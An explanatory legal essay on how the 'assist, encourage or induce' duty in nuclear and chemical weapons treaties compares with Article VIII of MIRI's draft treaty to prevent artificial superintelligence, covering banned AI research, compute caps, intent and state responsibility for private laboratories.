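# Intangible technology transfer and the duty not to assist foreign AI research

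## The duty not to assist, and the AI treaty text that extends it to research

A non-assistance duty is a treaty obligation not to help, encourage or induce others to do what the treaty restricts. The best-known example dates from 1968 and concerns nuclear weapons. Since 2025, drafters of model treaties on artificial intelligence have borrowed its wording for rules about research, where people routinely help each other. A computer scientist might post a paper on a cheaper way to train language models, and her department might admit a doctoral student from abroad to work on the same problem. A former colleague might spend two weeks advising a developer in another country, and a cloud company might rent that developer a few thousand chips by the hour. If their government has promised not to assist a forbidden kind of AI research, which of these everyday acts would break the promise?

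No treaty restricting frontier AI research is currently in force. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The paper sets out a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. Article VIII of the treaty forbids help with certain research and lists the forms such help can take.

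### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Developers train it by running a program with billions of numerical settings over an enormous body of text and other material, while an automatic procedure adjusts the settings to improve the outputs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names compute (the computing power used to train or run models), algorithms and data as the main drivers of progress. Skilled people find the algorithms and prepare the data, so for legal purposes they count as an input too.

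Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps in it, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion of these a second at 16-bit precision. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, of 15,840. Chips are the input to AI training that governments can most easily watch, partly because customs officers can stop shipments of them. Production also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips inside them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

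Lawyers use the term "intangible technology transfer" for passing on controlled knowledge without shipping an object, whether by file, conversation, teaching or remote access. People can share an algorithm through a paper, a code file or an explanation at a whiteboard, and they can share a dataset or a method for cleaning one in much the same way. Customs officers can't stop these transfers by inspecting cargo. A customer abroad can also log in and use chips that stay where they are.

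How much this matters depends on how far better methods can substitute for more chips. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single idea can save more than that. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The MIRI draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and let anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about two years for one of 10^24. If methods improved threefold each year, a little over four years of research would reduce the two-year run to a week on undeclared machines. A cap on compute therefore becomes less effective over time if research is unrestricted, which is the reason the MIRI team gives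 for restricting research.

Finding a better method may also take very little hardware. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. But Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that identifying the ones that work at large scale takes much more compute.

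Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and repeat a common view that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. One hire can therefore transfer a good deal of knowledge to another country. Individual researchers may matter less in future, because AI systems are taking over part of the research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. Helping a foreign laboratory might then mostly mean giving it access to a good research model.

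*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) mathematically models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion of knowledge from the leader, which fades as the gap closes because there is less left to pick up. A leader that pauses therefore stays ahead for longer than its raw lead would suggest. The model is theoretical, and real diffusion is hard to measure, but it suggests that a duty not to pass on knowledge can take away only the part of a follower's speed that comes from diffusion.

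### The nuclear model

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I binds only these five, and it contains two promises that people often treat as one.

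Each of the five nuclear-weapon states promises "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever" a nuclear weapon or any other nuclear explosive, or control over one, directly or indirectly. Each also promises "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make or otherwise acquire them.

The promise not to transfer covers an object, or control of it, and applies to every recipient, including allies and armed groups. A state could break the promise not to assist without transferring any object, for example through a lecture or a drawing that helps another state towards a bomb. But the promise not to assist covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. On the wording alone, one of the five nuclear-weapon states may advise another on warhead design as long as it transfers no weapon. The text does not define how much help counts as assistance, or what "encourage"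 and "induce" add to it, and leaves both to treaty practice.

Article II places corresponding duties on non-nuclear-weapon states, which agree not to make nuclear weapons or "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. They do not promise to withhold assistance from others. Article III(2) bars every party from providing fissionable material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without international safeguards, but it does not cover knowledge. So if one non-nuclear-weapon state taught another to design a bomb, the state receiving the help would breach Article II, but the state giving it would not breach Article I or Article III(2).

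The NPT does not list the kinds of help it forbids. Supplier groups do much of the detailed work of deciding which goods and knowledge need a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of 48 governments that coordinate export rules for nuclear and nuclear-related items and technology. It first met in London in November 1975, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and has one set of guidelines for nuclear exports and another for nuclear-related exports. The group is not based on a treaty. Its guidelines take effect through national law, and the NSG considers whether a government has an export-control system that enforces them when deciding whether to admit it. In the United States, the Commerce Department applies the guidelines for dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

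The Wassenaar Arrangement serves a similar purpose for conventional arms and for dual-use goods and technologies in general. It succeeded the Cold War committee CoCom in 1996 and has 42 participating states, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The participants decide by consensus, and their decisions are politically binding but lack the force of a treaty. They agree on common control lists, and each state then, as the WTO describes it, applies its own export controls to the listed items. Because the group's remit includes "technologies", licensing officers have a working notion of controlled knowledge that the NPT never supplied.

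### Restricted, Controlled and Banned Research

The MIRI draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Parties would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cap is below what developers were already using when the draft was written.

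Article VIII adds the research rules, and its vocabulary has three levels. Restricted Research is the outer category. It comprises:

- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically cut the compute such systems need;
- methods of spreading training over many places so that it could escape monitored facilities, or of training so as to evade the FLOP limits;
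- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays free as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

A technical body of the coalition then sorts all Restricted Research into Controlled Research and Banned Research. Controlled Research may continue, but the state where it takes place must monitor it and open it to the technical body for review. Parties may not conduct, permit or assist Banned Research. The article contains no rule for sorting research into these two categories, so a researcher could determine from the treaty that a new training method is Restricted but not whether it is Banned.

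The commentary on Article VIII does little to narrow which research is banned. The MIRI team expects the ban to cover all research that might make AI cheaper to train or more capable, which goes well beyond the article's "significantly" and "dramatically". Scher's later work on verifying such a ban explicitly leaves aside which research it should cover. The head of the technical body could also change the scope immediately for security reasons, for up to thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Nobody has written the list of Banned Research, which would determine the exact scope of a duty not to assist it.

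### Eight ways to help

Under the non-assistance duty in Article VIII, paragraph 4, parties "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research". The paragraph lists eight examples: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration.

The draft names publishing and teaching, so the computer scientist's paper would be forbidden if its subject were Banned, as would a graduate seminar on the same method. Supervising covers the doctoral student's adviser. Funding would cover a research grant, and procuring would cover buying research from a contractor. Hosting might mean receiving a visiting scholar, housing a customer's servers or keeping code on a public website, and the draft has no definition that settles the question.

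Consulting is not among the eight listed forms of assistance. That probably makes little difference, because the word "including" marks the eight as examples, and paid advice to a banned project is a clear case of assisting. Whether the cloud company is covered depends on the phrase "providing controlled tools or chips". The draft does not define a controlled chip for this purpose, and renting out time on a machine is not obviously the same as providing the machine. The commentary on another article raises the possibility that customers in states that have not joined the treaty might keep renting chips in member states under supervision, which suggests that the team did not regard every such rental as forbidden assistance.

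The team made the list so long because modern research is easy to divide between countries. In its example, a company in one state hires a worker in a second state, who remotely operates chips in a third. If the treaty forbade only the conduct of Banned Research, the company's home state could argue that nobody on its soil had run an experiment. The worker's state could answer that the project belonged to a foreign firm, and the state with the data centre could say that it had only sold electricity and machine time. Under paragraph 4, funding the research, doing the work and providing the chips are each a breach where they occur, so no government has to settle where the research itself took place.

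The wording of paragraph 4 does not fully match this reason, because it addresses only states that are parties, whereas the company and the data-centre operator in the example are private. An earlier paragraph of the same article obliges each state to prohibit and prevent Banned Research by anyone in its jurisdiction, but it does not mention private assistance to Banned Research elsewhere. The commentary makes clear that the team wants each state to answer for all these activities on its territory. Read strictly, the text does not require this, and a government that wanted to spare its cloud industry could argue that it had not itself provided any assistance. Adding a sentence that obliges states to prevent their companies and residents from giving such help would fix this.

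The paragraph also contains no condition about knowledge or intent. On its wording alone, it applies in the same way to a lecturer whose course later turns out to have been useful to a secret project and to one who taught the project's staff on purpose.

### How far the wording moves from the NPT

The draft keeps "assist" and "encourage", drops "induce" and adds "share". Dropping "induce" may make little difference, since someone who induces a laboratory to take up Banned Research will usually do it with money or encouragement, and paragraph 4 covers both. Adding "share" matters more, because states share knowledge in a way that they do not share warheads, and the word makes passing on results an offence in itself, without proof that it helped anybody.

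A larger change is that the MIRI draft prohibits assisting Banned research, whoever carries it out, whereas the NPT prohibits assisting another state to acquire a weapon. Teaching a Banned method to citizens is therefore as much a breach as teaching it to foreigners. The same would seem to hold for helping a project in a non-party, because the classification of research as Banned has no territorial limit. Export control is built around borders and foreign recipients, so a state that relied on export law alone to carry out paragraph 4 would fail to cover domestic assistance.

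The duty in paragraph 4 also binds every party, while the assistance clause in NPT Article I binds only five states. The wider scope makes sense for AI, because a capable laboratory, a useful professor or a large data centre could be in almost any rich country.

The MIRI team modeled Article I of its draft agreement on NPT Article I, but thought a promise not to help others build superintelligence was too weak on its own. The team argues in its commentary on the article that a single success anywhere would be a catastrophe. Nuclear history supports the team's view that such a promise is not enough. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after having been a party. The draft would instead have parties promise not to develop superintelligence themselves, to prevent its development within their borders, and to assist, or at least not impede,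 reasonable measures by other parties to stop it in non-parties.

### The earlier version and other drafts

An earlier version of the text appeared with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a worldwide halt. It is on the book's website as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its assistance clause has the same three verbs and eight examples, but the categories of research it covers are much wider. *Article VIII* of this version restricts any change to the methods for creating frontier models that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", with no size threshold. It also restricts training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

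A paper showing how to make training two percent cheaper would be Restricted under the earlier version but probably not under the November one. A guide to training small models on a home computer would also be Restricted under the earlier version, while the later text restricts it only if the method could help superintelligence escape monitoring or was made to evade the limits. Both versions sort research into Controlled and Banned afterwards, so neither example would necessarily be Banned. But the sorting body would have far more research to consider under the earlier version, and far more teaching and publishing would risk a ban. Different states would also make the decision, since the earlier version has a fifteen-member council settle most questions by majority, without the American and Chinese vetoes in the later draft.

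An older proposal has no such duty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Each party would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above it. The ban on transfer corresponds to the transfer promise of the NPT, but the treaty has no equivalent of the NPT's assistance promise. The text defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that cuts the cost of AI development or raises capabilities, but no article restricts it. Instead, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling, because they recognize that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Under this treaty the paper, the student and the consulting trip would all be lawful. The cloud rental would be a problem only if the customer trained a system above the ceiling, because the host state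 would then presumably have failed to prohibit development on its own soil.

| Text | States it binds | Forbidden acts | What they apply to | Examples in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article I, assistance promise | Five nuclear-weapon states | Assist, encourage, induce | A non-nuclear-weapon state making or acquiring nuclear weapons | None |
| Miotti, Article II | Every party | Develop, deploy, transfer, possess, use | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | None |
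| Draft on the book's website, Article VIII | Every party | Assist, encourage, share | Banned Research, from five broad categories | Eight forms of help |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | Every party | Assist, encourage, share | Banned Research, from four narrower categories | The same eight |

Work from 2026 has mostly built on the November text without changing the clause. MIRI's *Summary*, from May, repeats it in plain language: no signatory may "conduct, assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research. Scher uses the draft as a basis for studying verification. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts the draft's compute cap to ask how such an agreement should end, and concedes that a cap alone would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke also assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some states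 with a small but real capacity for frontier AI stay out. Those states would benefit most from help from inside the agreement.

None of this is close to adoption. When the MIRI draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Governments' work on military and security uses of AI has moved more slowly and towards less binding results. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 the UN secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026.

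## What "assist, encourage or induce" means in weapons treaties

The verbs "assist, encourage or induce" appear together in several weapons treaties, but international law has no clear definition of them. Lawyers infer their meaning from dictionaries, what negotiators said, what governments have done since, and the general law on when one state is responsible for helping another. Most of that material concerns warheads, landmines and air bases, so applying it to AI research involves some guesswork.

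### Helping, urging and rewarding

Assistance means help of any kind. *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, a briefing note by the International Committee of the Red Cross on the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, quotes a standard commentary on the chemical weapons treaty that counts money, scientific know-how and specialised staff as assistance. *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the ban treaty, also counts expert information and the loan of nuclear scientists. So a government that sent engineers from a state laboratory to fix a forbidden training run abroad would be assisting it.

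Encouraging means persuading someone to start or continue a forbidden activity. An attempt counts even if it fails (Casey-Maslen 2018, *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*). A minister who publicly backed a foreign laboratory's forbidden project would be encouraging it. So would a government that announced a prize for the first team to complete one, even if no team ever received money or engineers.

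The dictionary that the ICRC uses defines "induce" as succeeding in persuading someone, while the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor defines it as offering something in exchange for the forbidden act. Suppose a government promises to buy a forbidden model once a foreign laboratory has built it. The government has induced the work as soon as it makes the offer under the Monitor's definition, but only once the laboratory has agreed under the dictionary's. The prize is also an offer in exchange for a result, so it could count as inducement as well as encouragement.

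The Monitor treats every inducement as also an encouragement, and the legal consequences are the same whichever verb applies. Whether an act counts as assistance matters more, because the proof is different. Proving assistance requires showing that the act helped the forbidden work along, while proving encouragement or inducement requires showing that it made the work more attractive to whoever was doing it.

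The main dispute over encouragement concerns NATO. In its 2010 strategy document, which was in force when Casey-Maslen wrote, NATO declared that it would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed. He concluded that a member could not join the ban treaty and keep endorsing that language, though it could stay in the alliance if it openly disavowed support for nuclear weapons, for instance in a footnote to the next joint statement. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the negotiations, considered the treaty incompatible with its alliance obligations and voted against it. If an AI treaty also prohibited encouragement, a party that signed a summit declaration welcoming an ally's forbidden project might be in breach until it withdrew its support.

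### How the clause grew

Treaties after the NPT kept the verbs and changed almost everything around them.

| Treaty and clause | States it binds | Whom they may not help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968), Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, or control over them |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | Every party | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Manufacture or otherwise acquire the banned agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery |
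| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992), Article I(1)(d) | Every party | Anyone | Any activity the convention prohibits to a party |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 1(1)(e) | Every party | Anyone | Any activity the treaty prohibits to a party |

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) extended the duty to all parties but left out private recipients. A party that helped a terrorist group make a toxin would not have breached the wording of the assistance clause, though giving the group the toxin would have breached the ban on transfers in the same article. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) closed that gap with the word "anyone". In *Information About the Convention*, India's national authority for the CWC (NACWC) reads the clause as covering help to individuals, groups and other states.

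The last column matters more for research. The NPT and the BWC forbid helping others make or acquire the items they cover. The CWC instead forbids help with anything that a party may not do itself. That list, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, begins with developing chemical weapons and includes military preparations to use them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has the same clause and an even longer list, which includes testing, possession and threats of use. Both the CWC and the TPNW therefore plainly cover help at the development stage, long before there is a weapon to acquire.

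Both clauses also contain the phrase "in any way". Negotiators left those words out of the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, according to Casey-Maslen, because several NATO members wanted to keep planning operations with the United States, which uses such weapons.

The breadth of the assistance clause has probably kept some states from joining the TPNW. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are joining. Neither the nine nuclear-armed states nor the allies that rely on American nuclear protection attended the treaty's first review conference, which ended in December 2026. The clause is not the only obstacle to joining, since nuclear-armed states would also have to give up their arsenals. But it is a large part of the problem for the allies, because they would have to stop supporting another state's weapons.

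### What the NPT negotiators said

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT, and a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva argued over the drafts until 1968. The committee disagreed about how early in the making of a bomb the ban should begin. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, compared manufacture to a long ladder with many rungs. She said that banning only the last rung would come too late, but that governments would find it difficult to look into what scientists do in their laboratories and would resent the intrusion. She wanted the ban to begin somewhere in the middle.

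The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define the point at which "manufacture" begins. The United States thought a full definition impossible and gave examples instead. Building a prototype would count, as would making parts that had no use outside a nuclear explosive, but enriching uranium for a civilian programme under international inspection would not. In other cases, facts indicating that the purpose was a bomb would tend to show a violation. The ban on assistance starts at the same point, because it forbids help to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. Drafters at one stage included help with preparing to manufacture and with testing, but later removed both. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore argue that it may accept help with early work that does not yet amount to manufacture. The MIRI draft bans laboratory research itself, which Myrdal thought was beyond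 the reach of a ban.

The negotiators also knew that Article II does not stop one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another. In September 1967 the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed that non-nuclear-weapon states make the same promise as the nuclear-weapon states. Its delegate feared that a party with aggressive designs might help a state outside the treaty get the bomb, then claim to have kept to the letter of its obligations. The two superpowers refused, saying they would treat such help as a violation anyway, because a state that gave it would presumably be seeking a weapon of its own. They added that Article III(2) already required safeguards on nuclear supplies.

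Neither answer is very convincing. Article III(2) concerns supplies "for peaceful purposes", in the wording of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, so it doesn't obviously apply to uranium that a state sends openly for a bomb, as the legal scholar Mason Willrich argued at the time. Elizabeth Young, a British writer on arms control, thought that a government determined to get a bomb might hire foreign help and leave the treaty at the last moment. The American delegate had conceded that the treaty permitted whatever it did not specifically forbid. The superpowers' assurances have some value, because interpreters may turn to the negotiating record when a treaty's words are unclear, but Article II is clear enough on this point and doesn't contain the promise.

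A more likely reason for the refusal is that an amendment might have reopened the question of help to the nuclear powers. Early drafts from both superpowers would have barred non-nuclear-weapon states from giving them such help, but the final text does not. It also does not stop the five nuclear powers from helping one another. The United States was then helping Britain design and build warheads and meant to continue. India objected that a less advanced nuclear power could use such help to catch up. A leading AI country might have much the same worry about a follower.

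Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, examined whether a nuclear-weapon state may station its bombs on an ally's territory, train the ally's pilots to drop them and plan their use jointly. She found that the treaty's words, its negotiating record and 57 years of practice support both answers. The only clear rule she found prohibits handing over control of the weapons in wartime. The United States holds that the treaty does not address training. The TPNW would leave no such doubt, because it prohibits using nuclear weapons and the ICRC gives training others to use them as a standard example of assistance. The treaties differ on this point because they attach the same verbs to different activities.

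### Causal link and contribution

Almost any dealing between two countries helps someone do something, so lawyers look for limits on what counts as assistance. The ICRC reads the TPNW clause as requiring both a sufficiently strong causal link and a particular state of mind. The treaty's negotiators never expressly discussed the causal link, so the ICRC infers it from declarations that states made under the landmine treaty and from the general law of state responsibility.

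On this view, conduct is assistance if it contributes significantly to a forbidden activity, or would do so in the normal course of events. The help may be indirect, and the recipient need not have depended on it, but a remote or minimal contribution is not enough. Likewise, conduct is encouragement or inducement if it made the activity significantly more attractive.

It is unclear how much help counts as contributing "significantly". The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, used the word in its commentary on state responsibility, but a few paragraphs later it mentioned assistance that contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a study for Chatham House, prefers "significantly", the stricter standard, partly because the commission repeated it in 2011. She gives the example of a state that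 lets another's bombers refuel at its base on the way to an unlawful attack. The bombers might have got there anyway, but the base made the attack materially easier. She doubts that help is enough if it only frees up the recipient's own resources.

By that standard, an engineer who repairs a forbidden training run that keeps crashing has contributed significantly, even if the local team would have found the fault within a month. Someone who explains the basics of machine learning to one member of the team probably has not. With AI, engineers can roughly estimate how much time or compute a piece of help saved, while a comparable estimate is hard to make for an air base. Neither existing treaties nor the MIRI draft set a threshold in such terms.

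The ICRC argues that assisting is an offence of its own under the TPNW, so a helper is in breach even if the forbidden activity never takes place. For example, a state that sends engineers to a project that later collapses has still breached the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor agrees but adds that the activity must be under way or imminent, not just theoretically possible. This limit matters for research because a result that is harmless today might be useful to a forbidden project in ten years.

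Some governments read "assist" much more narrowly. The landmine treaty has the same assistance clause, and Australia declared on ratifying it that "assist" meant "actual and direct physical participation" in a prohibited activity. If that were the general meaning, an AI treaty's ban on assistance would not cover advice, money or published research. Britain's reading was broader and included planning with others to use mines, training them to do so, and asking a non-party to lay mines. Most parties that have stated a view favour a broad reading, according to the ICRC, and the clause's words "in any way" support it. But several states, including Britain and Australia, declared that merely taking part in joint operations with a country that uses mines is not assistance.

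### Knowledge and intent

A state that acts in order to help a forbidden activity clearly has the necessary state of mind. It is less clear whether a state does if it knows what its help will do but acts for another reason, such as profit or friendship. During the TPNW negotiations, Sweden proposed inserting "intentionally" before the three verbs, but the other states did not accept it. The ICRC infers that most of them did not want to limit the clause to intent, and concludes that knowledge is enough. The record is mixed, however. During the talks, Austria spoke of "knowingly" allowing the transit of weapons, but after the treaty's adoption its disarmament chief described the clause as covering measures with the "object and purpose" of active support. The rejection of Sweden's amendment is better evidence than this later description, which came from one government after the text was final.

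The ICRC would require a state to be reasonably sure that its actions could make a significant difference to the forbidden activity. A tribunal could infer from the facts that the state was reasonably sure of this. A state that ships enriched uranium to a country with an active weapons programme will have trouble pleading ignorance, though it may try to show that it did not know. The AI equivalent might be a government lending a team of specialists in very large training runs to a laboratory that has announced that it intends to build superintelligence.

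General international law seems to require more. According to Moynihan, commentators accept actual knowledge or near certainty. The Netherlands proposed adding cases in which a state "should have known", but the International Law Commission did not adopt the proposal. Most commentators also think that the assisting state must know of the specific illegality as well as the general circumstances. In Bosnia's 2007 case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice did not find Serbia complicit in genocide, because the evidence had not shown that Serbia knew of the specific intent that makes killing genocide. Similarly, a state that shares a general research method may know that a foreign laboratory trains large models without knowing that one of them is forbidden.

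The knowledge must also belong to the state body that gives the help, so a ministry could avoid responsibility by not asking what its visiting scientists do. Moynihan advises governments to make thorough enquiries before they assist anyone, but drafters who want a treaty to punish wilful ignorance would be wise to include "should have known" in its text. The MIRI clause has no mental element, so a tribunal would have to choose between these standards or apply none.

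### Money and ordinary trade

When governments negotiated the TPNW, they disagreed more over financing than over any other form of assistance. Cuba, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines and several others wanted to add the word "finance" to the clause on assistance. Austria, Mexico, Mozambique and South Africa replied that "assist" already covered financing. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a project that tracks investment in nuclear weapons producers, has collected their statements.

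The two sides had somewhat different things in mind, though. Austria agreed that a government loan for another country's nuclear weapons would be assistance, but worried that a separate ban on financing would raise awkward questions about commercial banks, such as whether one could still lend to a company that made a few weapons parts among other things. Peru, by contrast, wanted to cover financial services to companies making key components. Ireland thought finance was assistance when the state, or someone acting on its behalf, provided it. The final text doesn't mention financing, but Cuba declared on ratifying that the clause forbids it.

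Kazakhstan proposed prohibiting the funding of "any research in the field of nuclear weapons" except research on disarmament. The treaty does not include this proposal either, but it is closer than anything else in these statements to the MIRI ban on funding forbidden AI research.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor now regards a loan earmarked for making nuclear weapons as unlawful assistance, along with a controlling or otherwise significant shareholding in a company that makes them. It does not regard buying a few shares in such a company as unlawful in itself. The Monitor applies the rule to private banks and individuals as well as governments. The ICRC is more cautious, and accepts that the prohibition covers financing only where it meets the usual tests of contribution and knowledge.

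The case against government loans for a weapons programme looks strong, since even the states that opposed the extra word agreed on it. The case against private investors is much weaker because it depends on a reading that Austria, for one, seems to have wanted to avoid. The distinction between earmarked and general money may also be less useful for AI companies than for an arms manufacturer that also makes airliners. A laboratory that spends nearly all its money on chips and researchers for frontier models will spend most of a general investment on the same work that an earmarked one would fund.

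Some governments also feared that the provision would harm unrelated trade in goods and services. The Netherlands asked for definitions of the three verbs, and Singapore called the provision unclear. Casey-Maslen says that a supplier breaks the rule when it knows that the recipient will use the goods or know-how for a nuclear weapon. When he wrote this, he worked for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had an interest in persuading hesitant states that the clause was manageable. But the ICRC reaches much the same conclusion, and adds that export controls already deal with most goods with both civilian and weapons uses.

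This answer depends heavily on the knowledge test, which will be harder to apply to AI. Few buyers have an innocent use for a warhead component, but chips, cloud services and training methods have innocent uses nearly everywhere, so a supplier can infer little about a customer's intentions from the goods alone.

### Helping a state that has made no promise

If a treaty has no assistance clause, general international law might still prohibit assistance through Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly aids or assists another state in an internationally wrongful act that would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds states without their signature.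 The assisting state is responsible for its assistance, while the other state remains responsible for the act itself.

Suppose state A has joined an AI treaty with a cap on training runs and state B has not. B trains a model far above the cap, and A sends engineers to help. B has broken no rule, because a treaty cannot bind a state that never agreed to it. A has therefore not assisted a wrongful act, and Article 16 does not apply.

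Responsibility under Article 16 also fails when the roles are reversed. If B sends engineers to help A exceed the cap, A has acted wrongfully, but B would have been free to do the same thing at home. Moynihan gives the example of China helping Britain violate a right that exists only in the European Convention on Human Rights. China is not a party to that convention, so it would not be responsible under Article 16.

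| Helper | State receiving help | Does Article 16 apply? | Does a clause like that of the TPNW apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | Yes | Yes |
| Party | Non-party | No, since the recipient breaks no rule | Yes |
| Non-party | Party | No, since the rule does not bind the helper | No |
| Non-party | Non-party | No | No |

The table covers a ban that exists only in the treaty. If the ban became customary law, it would bind states that never signed the treaty, and Article 16 could apply to them too.

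A clause modelled on the CWC or TPNW covers help to a non-party because it forbids help with "any activity prohibited to a State Party". The test is whether the recipient's conduct would be forbidden if the recipient were a party. Casey-Maslen confirms that the TPNW's prohibition applies whether or not the state receiving the help has joined. Under an AI treaty, help to non-parties would be the usual case, because the laboratories most in need of outside help with forbidden work would probably be in countries that had not joined.

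Article 16 is narrower in other ways. It covers help to states but not to companies or individuals, and it applies only if the wrongful act takes place. It also excludes mere encouragement, so a government that only encouraged a forbidden project would not be responsible under Article 16, even if it breached a treaty that forbids encouragement.

The same logic limits what the compliance figures for the TPNW can prove. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 40 states whose conduct in 2024 was at odds with the assistance clause, but only Kazakhstan was a party to the treaty. The other 39 were not bound by the clause, so they did not breach it.

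### Acts of the state and acts of private people

Companies and universities do most AI research, while treaties bind governments. International law treats a private person's conduct as the state's own only in certain situations, and the International Law Commission lists the main ones. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as a ministry or an army, and for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

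General support for a group does not make a state responsible for what the group does. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own backing of the contra rebels, but attributed the rebels' acts to it only in particular instances where it had taken part or given directions. By analogy, a government does not become responsible for an AI company's foreign consulting just by subsidising the company, but it would be responsible if it told the company to send the consultants.

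Many treaties therefore add a separate duty to stop private people from doing what the state may not do. Article 5 of the TPNW requires each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by people or on territory under its control, including through criminal penalties. Since assisting is a prohibited activity, the duty covers private assistance too. The CWC has a similar article, and one national ordinance implementing it copies the assistance clause almost word for word after the opening "No person shall". Article IV of the BWC is weaker as worded, because it requires parties to prevent development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention but does not mention assistance.

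The NPT contains no such duty, and Egypt again tried to add one. Its amendment would have obliged the nuclear powers to ensure that no person or company under their jurisdiction took part in acts the treaty forbade. Its delegate argued that firms independent of the state played a large part in the arms business, and that the treaty should not depend on differences between national legal systems. The Soviet delegate replied that the existing articles were broad enough. The American delegate said that US law gave the government control of all nuclear weapons work, so governments' promises were the ones that mattered. Egypt did not press the amendment. The American answer may have been adequate for warheads in 1967, but it would not work for AI, because no government has comparable control over research in its private laboratories.

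A duty to prevent usually requires a state to make reasonable efforts, not to succeed. If a company smuggles know-how to a forbidden project despite decent laws and serious enforcement, its home state has probably met its duty. This kind of duty works less well for information, because a state can sometimes recover a shipment it failed to stop, but once someone has published a secret there may be nothing left to prevent.

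The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor goes further and says a state is responsible when a company operating there makes key components for a nuclear weapon, apparently even if the government was neither involved nor careless. That is hard to reconcile with the International Law Commission's rules. The safer view is that the state is in breach if the company acted on its behalf or if the state failed in a duty to prevent the company's conduct.

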